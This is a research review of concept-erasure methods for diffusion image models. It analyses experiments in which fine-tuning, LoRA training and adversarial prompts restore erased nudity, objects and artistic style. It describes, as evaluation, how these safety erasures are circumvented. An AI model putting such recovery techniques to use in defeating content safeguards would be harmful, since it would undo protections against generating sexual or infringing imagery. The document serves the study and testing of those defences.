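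To score a model, Gao and colleagues gave it prompts from the nudity subset of I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and ran a nudity detector on the images it generated. All the published scores are multiples of 1/142, which suggests that they scored 142 images per model. If so, each image changes the score by 0.7 percentage points, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The results table has no error bars from repeated runs.

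These are the nudity scores, in per cent. The original model scores 97.18.

| Erasure method | Before | Harmful (five prompts), 50 steps | 100 | 200 | 300 | Harmless, 100 steps | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 6.34 | 19.01 | 21.83 | 30.28 | 34.51 | 13.38 | 14.79 |
| ESD-u-3 | 3.52 | 26.76 | 38.73 | 36.62 | 33.80 | 4.93 | 6.34 |
| ESD-f-3 | 6.34 | 32.39 | 56.34 | 60.56 | 55.63 | 16.90 | 14.79 |
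| SDD | 1.41 | 33.10 | 57.04 | 52.11 | 54.23 | 16.20 | 18.31 |
| UCE | 16.90 | 36.62 | 44.37 | 47.89 | 36.62 | 25.35 | 26.76 |
| RECE | 4.93 | 16.20 | 19.72 | 22.54 | 22.54 | 9.86 | 7.75 |

### Equal scores, unequal speeds

Before fine-tuning, ESD-u-1 and ESD-f-3 each produced nudity in 9 of 142 images. After 100 steps on the five-prompt set, the counts were 31 and 80. SDD would have seemed the safest of the six judging by initial outputs alone, with nudity in only 2 images, but it had the highest count after 100 steps, at 81.

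If the threshold is half of the test images, ESD-f-3 and SDD reach it between steps 51 and 100, and the other four don't reach it within 300 steps. Savings still can't be calculated without a step count for a never-trained model. Some of the recovery must be new learning, because the training images came from a different generator and show the concept directly.

The ranking also depends on when the testers stop. ESD-u-1 and ESD-u-3 train the same layers and differ only in strength. Nudity started lower with the stronger erasure but returned faster, reaching 38.73% at step 100 compared with 21.83% for the weaker one. By step 300 they were one image apart. The choice of images matters as well. With the single-prompt set, ESD-u-1 reached 53.52% by step 300 and UCE reached 57.75%, both about 20 points more than with the five-prompt set, while RECE ended at 22.54% with either set.

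No model returned to the original score of 97.18%, and the highest in the table is 60.56%. Later papers sometimes describe a faster recovery. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites Gao and colleagues and one other paper for the statement that as few as 20 steps on harmful images can largely restore a model's unsafe capability. Gao and colleagues' first measurement after fine-tuning was at 50 steps, when none of their erased models had reached half of the original score on either harmful set.

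Several curves fall after a peak. UCE drops from 68 images at step 200 to 52 at step 300. On the single-prompt set, ESD-f-3 falls from 51.41% at step 100 to 40.14% at step 200, then rises to 59.86% at step 300. Gao and colleagues also scored ESD-f-3 with Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, which helps separate real dips from noise. On the single-prompt set, the checker's score also falls, from 48.59% to 38.73%, then rises to 58.45%, so the model probably did generate fewer images with nudity at step 200. On the five-prompt set, the nudity score falls by 5 points between steps 200 and 300 while the checker's score rises by 3.5, so that fall is probably noise.

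Overfitting may explain the real dips. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an ESD-erased model on 20 images in Van Gogh's style and saw the style return by step 100. After that, the outputs grew more similar to the training images and matched the prompts less well, apart from a brief improvement around step 1,300. An overfitted model may respond unpredictably to I2P prompts, which are worded very differently from the captions it trained on. In relearning tests, a single late measurement can therefore mislead. UCE and ESD-u-1 look about equally resistant at step 300, but at step 200 UCE was almost 18 points higher.

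### Fine-tuning on dogs, desks and houses

Pictures of dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees can't teach a model what a naked person looks like, so if nudity returns after training on them, the knowledge must already have been in the weights. The harmless set is therefore a useful control even without a never-trained model for comparison.

Nudity returned in four of the six models, though much less than with the harmful images. SDD went from 2 images to 20 within 50 steps, and to 26 by step 300. ESD-f-3 went from 9 to 26 at step 200 before falling back to 21. ESD-u-1 rose from 9 to 21, and UCE from 24 to 38. The increases for ESD-u-3 (from 5 to 9) and RECE (from 7 to 11) are small enough to be due to chance.

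This is probably because these methods train the model to respond to certain prompts in an artificial way, and nothing in the new training preserves that response, so each step disturbs it a little, whatever the training images show.

The control has one weakness. An erased model that had been producing garbled pictures might start to produce ordinary people again, and the detector would wrongly flag some of them. Running the same harmless fine-tuning on a model trained on filtered data would show how large this effect is. For SDD, false alarms would have to account for about 24 extra images out of 142, which seems like too many.

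The gain from harmless images puts a lower limit on how much the model kept. After 100 steps, SDD had gained 14.8 points from the harmless images and 55.6 points from the harmful ones, so about a quarter of the recovery needed no pictures of nudity. The rest can't all be counted as new learning, because images of nudity also act on whatever knowledge of nudity remains, far more directly than images of desks do. A model that recovers little on harmless images may still have kept the concept. ESD-u-3 barely moved on the harmless set but gained 35 points in 100 steps on the harmful one, either because it learned quickly from the pictures or because it had knowledge that training on desks and dogs did not bring out.

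Fine-tuning can bring back other erased concepts too. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities with ESD, then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. The share of portraits that a classifier recognised as the erased people rose from 14.4% to 95.0%. With UCE, the share rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%. But UCE leaves most of the U-Net unchanged, so a concept that doesn't return under this kind of fine-tuning may still be in the weights.

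### Training a model to relearn slowly

Gao and colleagues' own proposal, meta-unlearning, adds a second objective to an existing erasure method, computed after simulated fine-tuning. Write $L_c(\theta)$ for the ordinary training loss on images of the erased concept, and $L_r(\theta)$ for the loss on images that the model should still be able to generate. One simulated fine-tuning step with step size $\tau$ gives the weights

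$$\theta' = \theta - \tau \nabla L_c(\theta)$$

Meta-unlearning then adjusts the starting weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$-L_c(\theta') - \zeta\left[L_r(\theta') - L_r(\theta)\right]$$

The first term is low if the model is still bad at generating the concept after the simulated step. The second term, weighted by $\zeta$, is low if the step has made the model worse at everything else.

A first-order expansion shows what the objective does to the weights. For a small step, the loss on the concept falls by about $\tau\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2$, and the loss on the other images changes by about $-\tau\,\nabla L_c^{T}\nabla L_r$. Substituting both gives

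$$-L_c(\theta) + \tau\lVert\nabla L_c(\theta)\rVert^2 + \tau\zeta\,\nabla L_c(\theta)^{T}\nabla L_r(\theta)$$

Minimising the first term makes the model worse at the concept before any fine-tuning, as an ordinary erasure method might. The second term shrinks the gradient. Progress per step depends on the square of the gradient's length, so a gradient a third as long gives about a ninth of the progress. The third term pushes the two gradients in opposite directions, so a step towards the concept is also a step away from related concepts the model had learned. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction. When they fine-tuned a meta-unlearned model on nudity and prompted it with "woman", the image after one step had no human features.

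Only the first of these terms concerns how well the model can generate the concept. The other two concern the slope of the loss at one point in weight space, and fine-tuning moves the weights away from that point. The self-destruction already shows signs of this, since the pictures of women improved again over the first 12 steps, although their quality stayed low.

These are the scores for the six models with meta-unlearning added:

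| Erasure method | Before | Harmful (five prompts), 50 steps | 100 | 200 | 300 | Harmless, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 0.00 | 8.45 | 13.38 | 23.94 | 26.06 | 4.23 |
| ESD-u-3 | 0.00 | 3.52 | 19.01 | 26.76 | 26.76 | 2.82 |
| ESD-f-3 | 0.00 | 2.11 | 26.06 | 38.03 | 33.10 | 5.63 |
| SDD | 0.00 | 20.42 | 45.07 | 42.25 | 48.59 | 7.75 |
| UCE | 1.41 | 24.65 | 28.17 | 30.28 | 25.35 | 4.23 |
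| RECE | 4.23 | 7.04 | 10.56 | 15.49 | 13.38 | 5.63 |

Every score is lower than without meta-unlearning, partly because most of these models began at zero. The rest of the gap is mainly due to slower relearning at the beginning. In the first 50 steps on the five-prompt set, the ordinary erased models gained 20.8 points on average and the meta-unlearned ones 10.1. In the next 50 steps, they gained 12.3 and 12.7 points. ESD-f-3 is the clearest case, because both versions gained 34 images between steps 50 and 100. The ordinary models were closer to their peaks by then and may have been slowing down anyway, so the comparison somewhat overstates the meta-unlearned models' relative speed. Still, a method that flattens the slope around the starting point and has less influence further away would be expected to produce this pattern.

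Gao and colleagues also attacked the RECE model with adversarial prompts, using a method called UnlearnDiffAtk. The attack succeeded on 64.79% of prompts against ordinary RECE and on 62.68% with meta-unlearning added, a difference of three prompts out of 142. Gao and colleagues present this as good news, because meta-unlearning had not weakened RECE's resistance to such attacks. But it also means that the model could still generate nudity for almost as many prompts as before, even though meta-unlearning had made the concept slower to relearn, reducing the score after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning from 19.72% to 10.56%.

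### Resisting 500 or 2,500 steps

Li, Gu and colleagues built their method, ResAlign, for a different threat: users who fine-tune an erased model on innocent pictures and bring nudity back by accident. Its objective is

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right]$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the model predicts noise badly on sexual images, $R$ keeps its other predictions close to the original model's, and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run. The bracket therefore penalises any ability to generate sexual images that fine-tuning restores. To make the model resist more than one fine-tuning recipe, the simulated runs vary in length (5 to 30 steps), learning rate, optimiser and images, and some use LoRA.

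After 200 training steps, ResAlign's nudity score rose from 0.1% to 1.9% on one harmless dataset and 6.9% on another. AdvUnlearn's rose from 1.8% to 10.4% and 29.8%, although it withstands adversarial prompts well. Meta-unlearning ended at 11.3% and 15.2%. The original model scores 36.0% on this test and 97.18% on Gao and colleagues', so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable. ResAlign's score also stayed low when Li, Gu and colleagues continued to 500 steps. The datasets include pictures of people, which makes them a weaker control than pictures of dogs and desks, but a harder test of whether a method resists relearning.

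When Li, Gu and colleagues mixed sexual images into the fine-tuning data, ResAlign's score rose with the share of those images, though it stayed well below the other methods'. They doubt that perfect resistance is possible, because an attacker can treat the recovery of unsafe behaviour as "a new learning task". For the same reason, fast relearning is ambiguous evidence that a model has retained a concept. Their analysis of why ResAlign works shows that, for small random changes to the weights, minimising the bracket is roughly the same as minimising the curvature of $L_{\text{harm}}$. The method therefore looks for a flat region, where moving the weights a little in any direction barely changes how harmful the model is. Such a region could surround a model that has lost the concept or one that has only hidden it, so the analysis isn't evidence of removal either.

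An independent retest suggests that some of the concept remains after ResAlign. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several erased models for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog. Nudity rose from 28% to 54% of test prompts in the model erased with UCE, but only from 12% to 14% in the one erased with ResAlign. However, adversarial prompts succeeded against ResAlign in 38% of cases, both before and after fine-tuning. These figures probably overstate nudity, since they also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies. Adversarial prompts succeeded twice as often against ESD (76%), so ResAlign makes the concept harder to reach by prompts as well as by training.

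GIFT, the method of Abdalla and colleagues, has the longest resistance on record. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes it as resisting up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images. The evidence is a figure with sample pictures from steps 500, 1,000 and 2,500, in which GIFT's outputs are noisy or fail to show the concept. These samples can't replace a relearning curve, because they don't show how many of the other outputs would have passed a detector.

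Of these methods, GIFT comes closest to trying to remove the concept. It trains the model to predict noise badly on images of the concept, and also pushes the activations that those images produce inside the U-Net towards random noise. Abdalla and colleagues include the second step because a network's output can fail while its inner layers still carry the information, and fine-tuning could then reconnect those layers to the output. GIFT alternates this training with training on safe images to preserve the model's other abilities. However, the noising step changes only the cross-attention layers, and Gandikota and colleagues' example of the two cars suggests that other layers store part of how a thing looks.

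The test on Van Gogh's style gives better evidence than the nudity images. The GIFT model produced nothing in his style until about step 600, compared with step 100 for ESD. After that, its outputs resembled the training paintings even when the prompt was for a cat, so it seems to have memorised the paintings without regaining the ability to apply the style. Liu and Zhang's style scores included no comparable check for copying. The GIFT result would fit a model that had lost the style, but also one with damaged cross-attention layers, which carry the prompt. Abdalla and colleagues found that GIFT models could still learn safe subjects with results close to the undefended model's, which counts against general damage but not against damage confined to prompts about Van Gogh.

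Resistance to one kind of fine-tuning may not carry over to another, and an attacker could choose which kind to use. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces a relearning attack, DiMRA, and a method called DiMUM, and reports that DiMUM holds up better against that attack.

### Slow learning with nothing to remove

Abdalla and colleagues' experiments with objects distinguish slow learning from removed knowledge more clearly than any of the nudity tests. They applied GIFT to 26 objects, including a tortoise plushie, then tried to teach the model each one with DreamBooth. Stable Diffusion had almost certainly never learned to draw that plushie, so the undefended model could stand in for one never trained on it. After the same fine-tuning, the GIFT models' pictures resembled the objects less than the undefended model's did. This points to negative savings.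 GIFT had slowed the learning of something the model had never known, so there was no knowledge to remove.

If a method can do this to an unknown object, it can presumably do it to a known one and leave the knowledge in place. SHACE, a method from Li, Xiong and colleagues, does something similar by construction. It runs an erasure procedure but keeps 30 of the U-Net's attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) exactly as they were in the original model. They erased guns, then fine-tuned on the dog photographs. Guns returned in 34% of test prompts without the frozen heads and in 6% with them, so the concept returned less often in the model that kept more of its original weights. They chose the heads that change least during fine-tuning, but freezing 30 heads at random worked about as well on ordinary prompts, with guns in 4%, so it isn't clear why freezing helps.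 They also warn that SHACE offers no general guarantee when someone fine-tunes on images of the erased concept itself.

A savings score can't distinguish this kind of slowness from forgetting. On Gao and colleagues' five-prompt set, ordinary ESD-f-3 passes a 30% threshold within 50 steps, and the meta-unlearned version passes it between steps 101 and 200. If a never-trained model needed 150 steps (an invented figure), savings would be at least 0.67 for the ordinary version and between −0.33 and 0.33 for the meta-unlearned one. A tester might conclude that the meta-unlearned model had lost the concept, even though a flatter slope over the first 50 steps could account for most of the difference.

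Ordinary ESD and SDD don't raise this problem because their objectives don't involve later fine-tuning. When developers have trained a model to resist fine-tuning, testers need evidence that doesn't depend on relearning speed, such as the adversarial prompts that still worked against the meta-unlearned RECE model.

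## Restoring nudity and Van Gogh's style with LoRA

An erasure method can unintentionally slow relearning by damaging a model so badly that it is hard to train on anything. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to restore nudity in nine versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each of which had it erased by a different method. Nudity stayed rarest in the three models with the worst image quality.

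In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (November 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues restored Van Gogh's style in six models from which it had been erased. After 100 training steps, five of the models produced the style in more than 80% of test images. The exception was AdvUnlearn, which erases concepts in the text encoder, while the training changed only the U-Net.

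Both groups trained a LoRA, but neither did the same with a never-trained model, so nobody can calculate savings from their results.

### Expanding six pictures to 33

Polowczyk and colleagues call their procedure MemoRa. The tester has the erased model and a few pictures of the erased concept, but not the original model. They began with six pictures per concept and expanded them to 33 to make the training data more varied.

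The expansion relies on DDIM inversion, which runs the sampler backwards. It adds the noise that the U-Net estimates instead of removing it, so the picture's latent becomes noisier at every step. Running the sampler forwards again from one of these noisy latents should roughly reproduce the picture. To get new pictures, Polowczyk and colleagues mixed the noisy latents of two pictures, $z^{(1)}$ and $z^{(2)}$, by spherical interpolation:

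$$\text{slerp}(z^{(1)}, z^{(2)}; p) = \frac{\sin((1-p)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,z^{(1)} + \frac{\sin(p\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,z^{(2)}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the two latents, and $p$ runs from 0 (only the first picture) to 1 (only the second). Spherical interpolation preserves the length of the latents, whereas a plain average would make the noise too weak for the sampler. Two latents of random noise are almost at right angles, so the point halfway between them has only about 71% of their length.

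The erased model then turned the mixtures back into pictures. In Polowczyk and colleagues' published code, the model starts 15 steps into a 50-step process, when the latent still contains much of the original layout. They trained a rank-4 LoRA on the 33 results for 500 steps, one picture per step, so each picture was used about 15 times. The captions used the concept's ordinary name, such as "a photo of the parachute", rather than a rare token as in DreamBooth. Training took about 15 minutes.

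This procedure makes it harder to compare erasure methods, because each erased model helped make its own training pictures. Polowczyk and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly erased model may redraw a picture without the concept. It would then train on weaker examples and might relearn slowly for this reason alone. Using the same six pictures for every model doesn't solve the problem if the 33 training pictures differ.

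### Nudity after 500 steps

The nine methods erase concepts in different ways. FMN (Forget-Me-Not) fine-tunes the model with a loss on its attention layers. SPM inserts small adapters that block the concept and leaves the original weights unchanged. MACE combines a formula-based edit with LoRA training. SalUn and SH (ScissorHands) identify the weights that matter most to the concept and change those. ED (EraseDiff) treats erasure as two nested optimisation problems. The other three methods are ESD, UCE and AdvUnlearn.

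Polowczyk and colleagues tested the models on I2P prompts. The reported scores are consistent with 142 images per model, the same number as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. An image counted as nudity if the detector found any exposed body part, even a foot or an armpit, which inflates the scores. In a second test, they used UnlearnDiffAtk to search for adversarial prompts.

They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. A lower FID means better images. The prompts for this test were 10,000 captions of everyday photographs, so a high FID indicates damage well beyond the erased concept. The original model has an FID of 17 and a nudity score of 100%.

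In this table, the nudity scores are percentages and the FID values are rounded:

| Erasure method | Nudity before LoRA | Nudity after LoRA | Adversarial prompts, before LoRA | Adversarial prompts, after LoRA | FID before LoRA | FID after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 88.03 | 92.96 | 97.89 | 97.89 | 17 | 22 |
| SPM | 54.93 | 80.99 | 91.55 | 94.36 | 17 | 21 |
| ESD | 20.42 | 68.31 | 73.24 | 91.55 | 18 | 23 |
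| UCE | 21.83 | 36.62 | 79.58 | 80.28 | 17 | 19 |
| MACE | 9.15 | 24.65 | 69.01 | 78.87 | 18 | 23 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.7 | 24.65 | 21.83 | 61.97 | 19 | 25 |
| SalUn | 1.41 | 9.15 | 18.31 | 54.93 | 34 | 25 |
| ED | 0.00 | 7.00 | 2.1 | 47.18 | 233 | 59 |
| SH | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.34 | 9.15 | 129 | 118 |

The number of images with nudity rose the most for ESD, from 29 to 97. For SPM, it rose from 78 to 115. Polowczyk and colleagues conclude that both methods erase nudity only shallowly. FMN had barely erased nudity to begin with.

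UCE and MACE must have kept most of what they needed to draw nudity. Before any LoRA training, adversarial prompts, which leave the weights unchanged, produced nudity in 79.58% of cases with UCE and 69.01% with MACE. The two models look much more resistant to the LoRA, with nudity in 52 and 35 images after it, but these low counts show that 500 steps of this training were a poor way to bring out what the models had kept.

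LoRA can also weaken an erasure less visibly than other kinds of fine-tuning. Li, Xiong and colleagues erased guns from a model with ESD and then trained it on photographs of a dog. With ordinary prompts, the share of images with guns rose from 2% to 24% after DreamBooth but only to 6% after LoRA training. With adversarial prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk, it rose from 20% to 51% after DreamBooth and to 60% after LoRA training. Someone who tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that LoRA training had barely affected the erasure.

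### Short-term and long-term forgetting

Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish short-term forgetting, in which a model recovers the concept quickly, from long-term forgetting, in which recovery is slow and takes more effort. The same erasure method can cause short-term forgetting of one concept and long-term forgetting of another.

Like Liu and Zhang, however, they scored each model only once after training, so they did not measure how quickly it recovered. Their division therefore separates models with high scores after 500 steps from models with low scores.

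They also offer a sign of each type of forgetting that doesn't depend on training. They took pictures of the erased concept, inverted them with the erased model and ran the sampler forwards again. ESD still reproduced the concept, which they interpret as short-term forgetting, while MACE changed the pictures more, which they interpret as long-term. But the adversarial prompts succeeded about as often against MACE (69.01%) as against ESD (73.24%), so MACE may have changed how the model responds to a picture of nudity without removing its ability to draw one.

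MACE also received both labels. After MACE had erased two celebrities, Polowczyk and colleagues trained a separate LoRA for each and combined the two. The example portraits resembled the celebrities again, and the researchers concluded that this erasure was shallow. The two findings don't contradict each other because the labels apply to each concept separately, but for the same reason, the labels can't be used to predict how a method will do on a new concept.

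They suggest that the two types differ in whether the model stays on the "manifold", roughly the set of realistic images within the much larger set of possible ones. On this account, short-term forgetting moves the model off the manifold, which is easy to reverse. In long-term forgetting, the model stays on the manifold and replaces the erased concept with something else, so FID for other concepts should hardly change.

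The nudity results contradict this. Polowczyk and colleagues present ED as an example of long-term forgetting, although its FID rose from 17 to 233. FID barely changed in the ESD and SPM models, whose forgetting they describe as shallow.

### Damage that looks like forgetting

ED's score of 0% means little because, according to Polowczyk and colleagues, the model constantly generates a clothed person. A model that does this can't generate nudity or anything else, such as a bus or a bowl of fruit. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced AdvUnlearn, leaves ED and SH out of its nudity comparison because their FID was above 100.

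To bring nudity back in the ED model, the LoRA first had to make the model respond to prompts again. It partly succeeded, lowering FID from 233 to 59. Ordinary prompts then produced nudity in only 10 images, but the success rate of adversarial prompts had risen from about 2% to 47%. It isn't clear how much of this came from knowledge that the damage had hidden and how much from the training pictures, which were meant to show nudity. Either way, the 0% before training was a poor guide to how much nudity the model could soon draw.

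The LoRA helped the SH model even less. After 500 steps, nudity was still at 0% and FID had only fallen from 129 to 118, so general image quality was still poor. The model may have been slow to learn from any pictures, so this result doesn't show that nudity was especially hard for it to relearn.

Polowczyk and colleagues' experiments with objects make it possible to compare damaged and undamaged models from the same erasure method. They used 50 prompts per object and counted the images that ResNet-50 recognised. Each image is worth two percentage points, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. These are the percentages before and after the LoRA:

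| Erasure method | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck | FID before LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 52 → 96 | 52 → 88 | 46 → 72 | 16–17 |
| SPM | 26 → 74 | 44 → 86 | 4 → 24 | 17 |
| ESD | 6 → 82 | 14 → 76 | 2 → 50 | 21–25 |
| SalUn | 8 → 86 | 10 → 66 | 2 → 52 | 17–19 |
| ED | 4 → 54 | 6 → 54 | 6 → 22 | 17–19 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 → 6 | 0 → 18 | 0 → 8 | 18 |
| SH | 2 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 69–106 |

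When SalUn erased nudity, it doubled the model's FID, and the LoRA restored nudity to only 9%. When it erased parachutes, FID stayed at 19, and the LoRA restored parachutes to 86%. ED's nudity model was also badly damaged and recovered to 7%, while its parachute and church models had nearly normal image quality and recovered to 54%. SH damaged the model whichever concept it erased, and the LoRA restored no concept to more than 2%.

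The concepts differ as well as the damage, so nudity might be harder to restore than a parachute even in an undamaged model. But nudity isn't always hard to restore with LoRA, since it returned to 68% in the ESD model. Damage is therefore a likely reason for at least part of the slow relearning in the SalUn, ED and SH models.

Damage can't explain every low score. SPM's image quality was as good as the original model's, but garbage trucks still returned in only 24% of images. SPM leaves all the original weights in place and adds adapters on top, so the model must still contain what it learned about garbage trucks. Adversarial prompts confirmed this by producing garbage trucks in 82% of cases before the LoRA. Relearning can therefore be slow even in an undamaged model that has kept all its knowledge of a concept.

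AdvUnlearn, the other undamaged model with low scores, is not a reliable substitute for the control that the ESD results lack. Its score rose only from 2% to 6% after 500 steps on parachute pictures. If this meant that the pictures alone can't easily teach a model to draw parachutes, ESD's rise to 82% must have come largely from retained knowledge. But AdvUnlearn may have improved so little for two reasons that wouldn't apply to a model that had never seen a parachute. The training pictures it produced may have contained fewer parachutes, and its altered text encoder may have prevented the U-Net from connecting the pictures to the word.

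### Newer models and likeness to the original

Polowczyk and colleagues repeated the parachute test on FLUX.1 [dev], a flow-matching model with a transformer in place of the U-Net. ESD suppressed parachutes completely, and the LoRA brought them back in 61% of images. UCE was much weaker, and parachutes appeared in 35% of images before the LoRA and 59% after. For nudity, they report that the restored models came very close to the original. Recovery with a LoRA is evidently not limited to Stable Diffusion 1.4. But FLUX.1 is also more capable and might learn a new object faster, so interpreting these scores requires a comparison with a FLUX.1 model that was never trained on the concept.

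They also measured how closely the restored pictures resemble the original model's pictures for the same prompts, using the cosine similarity between the pictures' CLIP vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. For nudity prompts, the ESD model's pictures scored 0.78 with the LoRA and 0.74 with adversarial prompts. The corresponding scores were 0.66 and 0.59 for AdvUnlearn, and 0.66 and 0.64 for MACE.

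A measure like this could help distinguish retained knowledge from new learning. The outputs should resemble the 33 training pictures if the model only learned from those, and the original model's outputs if it regained old knowledge. The comparison with adversarial prompts can't reliably separate the two, because UnlearnDiffAtk adds words to the prompt, which can change the whole scene. A better baseline would be a model never trained on the concept, with the same LoRA and the same prompt as the original model. If the erased model's outputs were closer to the original's than the baseline's were, that would point to retained knowledge.

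### Van Gogh's style within 100 steps

Li, Liu and colleagues mainly present a new erasure method, CeFlune. It records how strongly each linear layer responds during generation, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. It then fine-tunes only the layers whose two response patterns are not significantly correlated, using a training target similar to ESD's. To erase parachutes, CeFlune changed six layers, which hold about 1% of the model's parameters, while the ESD version in the same comparison changed 76%.

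Li, Liu and colleagues measure success by the erasure rate (ER), the share of generated images in which a detector doesn't find the erased concept. For a set of test images, it is

$$\text{ER} = 1 - \frac{\text{images in which the detector finds the concept}}{\text{all test images}}$$

A high erasure rate means the concept rarely appears, so the rate falls as a model relearns the concept. The relearning curve, $R(s) = 1 - \text{ER}(s)$, rises instead.

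In the fine-tuning test, a rank-4 LoRA was added to the U-Net's attention layers and trained for 100 steps on 2,000 pictures in Van Gogh's style, which the original model had generated from 200 prompts. CeFlune's erasure rate fell from 99% to 6.5% at step 50 and to 0% at step 100. AdvUnlearn's fell from 92% to only 72.5%. The other four models (ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune, which deletes selected weights) ended between 1.5% and 18.5%.

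Polowczyk and colleagues also tried to restore Van Gogh's style, with very different results. Here are both sets of scores as the percentage of images that a detector identified as Van Gogh's style:

| Erased model | Li and colleagues, before | After 100 steps | Polowczyk and colleagues, before | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 1 | 100 | – | – |
| ESD | 10 | 81.5–98.5 | 16 | 28 |
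| ConceptPrune | 25.5 | 81.5–98.5 | – | – |
| SPM | 46.5 | 81.5–98.5 | 64 | 68 |
| UCE | 56.5 | 81.5–98.5 | 78 | 78 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8 | 27.5 | 6 | 6 |

CeFlune suppressed the style best before training, but it was the only model to recover it completely afterward. It was also the most resistant to five attacks that search for prompts, input images or starting noise without changing the weights. Averaged over six concepts, those attacks succeeded in 23.69% of cases against CeFlune and 30.05% against AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn did far better than CeFlune in the fine-tuning test, so resistance to such attacks did not predict resistance to training.

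UCE hardly suppressed Van Gogh's style. Before the LoRA was added, the model edited with UCE still showed the style in more than half of the test images, so it was already above the 50% threshold for relearning.

With one picture per step, 100 steps use at most 100 of the 2,000 training pictures. CeFlune reached 93.5% after at most 50. The model probably trained on few of them more than once, so memorising individual pictures is much less likely than in Polowczyk and colleagues' training, which used each picture about 15 times.

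Fifty pictures can still teach a style, though, and three features of the test made that easier. The original model generated the training pictures, so they showed the style exactly as Stable Diffusion renders it. Li, Liu and colleagues kept only test prompts for which all five of the original model's images were detected as Van Gogh. And an image counted as Van Gogh if the detector ranked him among the ten most likely artists. Thick brushstrokes and swirling skies might be enough to put a picture on that list, even if the model had never trained on Van Gogh.

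A never-trained model might therefore also do well within 100 steps. CeFlune passed the 50% threshold by step 50. If a never-trained model needed 500 steps (an invented figure), savings would be at least 0.9, but if it needed 60, savings might be as low as 0.17. CeFlune left most of the model unchanged, which is a better reason to think the style survived than how quickly it returned. Li, Liu and colleagues present fast relearning as a possible advantage for developers who later want an erased concept back, not as proof of retention.

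The two experiments differ most on ESD, which recovered to 28% after 500 steps in one and to at least 81.5% after 100 steps in the other. Li, Xiong and colleagues say recovery may depend on the training data, the training objective, and the type and length of fine-tuning, among other things. Length can't explain this difference, because the longer training restored less.

The training pictures probably matter more. Li, Liu and colleagues used up to 100 different pictures from the original model, while Polowczyk and colleagues used 33 pictures that the erased model had partly redrawn. The detectors also differ. Polowczyk and colleagues counted an image only if Van Gogh was among the three most likely artists.

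Polowczyk and colleagues blame the detector for their low scores. They write that the restored paintings look very intense and differ slightly from the original style, but still have its main features. They conclude from the examples that the models hadn't forgotten the style in the long term. Their scores don't show this, though it may be true. Three of the six models they tested didn't improve at all, and SPM improved by only two images out of 50. If the detector misses images that are clearly in Van Gogh's style, they need a better detector or human judges before they can measure recovery.

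### AdvUnlearn and the text encoder

AdvUnlearn relearned Van Gogh's style slowly in both experiments, and general damage to the model is an unlikely reason. Li, Liu and colleagues measured how well each erased model's images matched 200 ordinary captions. After erasing Van Gogh's style, AdvUnlearn scored 25.75, the same as the original model and slightly above ESD (25.20) and CeFlune (25.40).

A more likely reason is which part of the model AdvUnlearn changes. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* compares training the U-Net with training the text encoder. Adversarial prompts for nudity succeeded 64.79% of the time against the U-Net version and 21.13% of the time against the text-encoder version, so AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder by default.

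Li, Liu and colleagues almost certainly tested the version of AdvUnlearn that changes the text encoder. They report that AdvUnlearn changed six linear layers, with 7.09 million parameters in total, to erase the parachute. This matches one of the twelve blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder.

The LoRA was in the U-Net. ESD and UCE leave the text encoder alone, so the words "Van Gogh" still produce the vectors that the U-Net originally learned to associate with his style. Training only has to repair the U-Net's response to those vectors. AdvUnlearn leaves that response intact but changes the text encoder, so "Van Gogh" no longer produces the right vectors. The LoRA has to build a new connection from the altered vectors to the style, much as DreamBooth connects a rare token to a particular dog. That could easily take more than 100 steps.

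This is an inference, because neither group tested it, but some other results are consistent with it. The AdvUnlearn paper combined its nudity-erasing text encoder with the U-Nets of other models. Adversarial prompts succeeded in 16% of cases with Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose U-Net is very similar to that of version 1.4. They succeeded in 43% with Protogen and 61% with DreamShaper, whose U-Nets differ more. The protection therefore depends partly on the U-Net that receives the altered vectors, and training the U-Net might weaken it. In Li, Gu and colleagues' tests, harmless fine-tuning on one dataset also undid most of AdvUnlearn's protection.

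AdvUnlearn may instead resist the LoRA because of its adversarial training, whether it is applied to the text encoder or the U-Net. Running the same LoRA on both versions would help decide between the two explanations. If the U-Net version relearned as fast as ESD, the location of the change would be the likely reason. Applying ESD to the text encoder would be a less useful comparison, because that raised FID to 59 when the concept was nudity, and damage to the model could again explain slow relearning.

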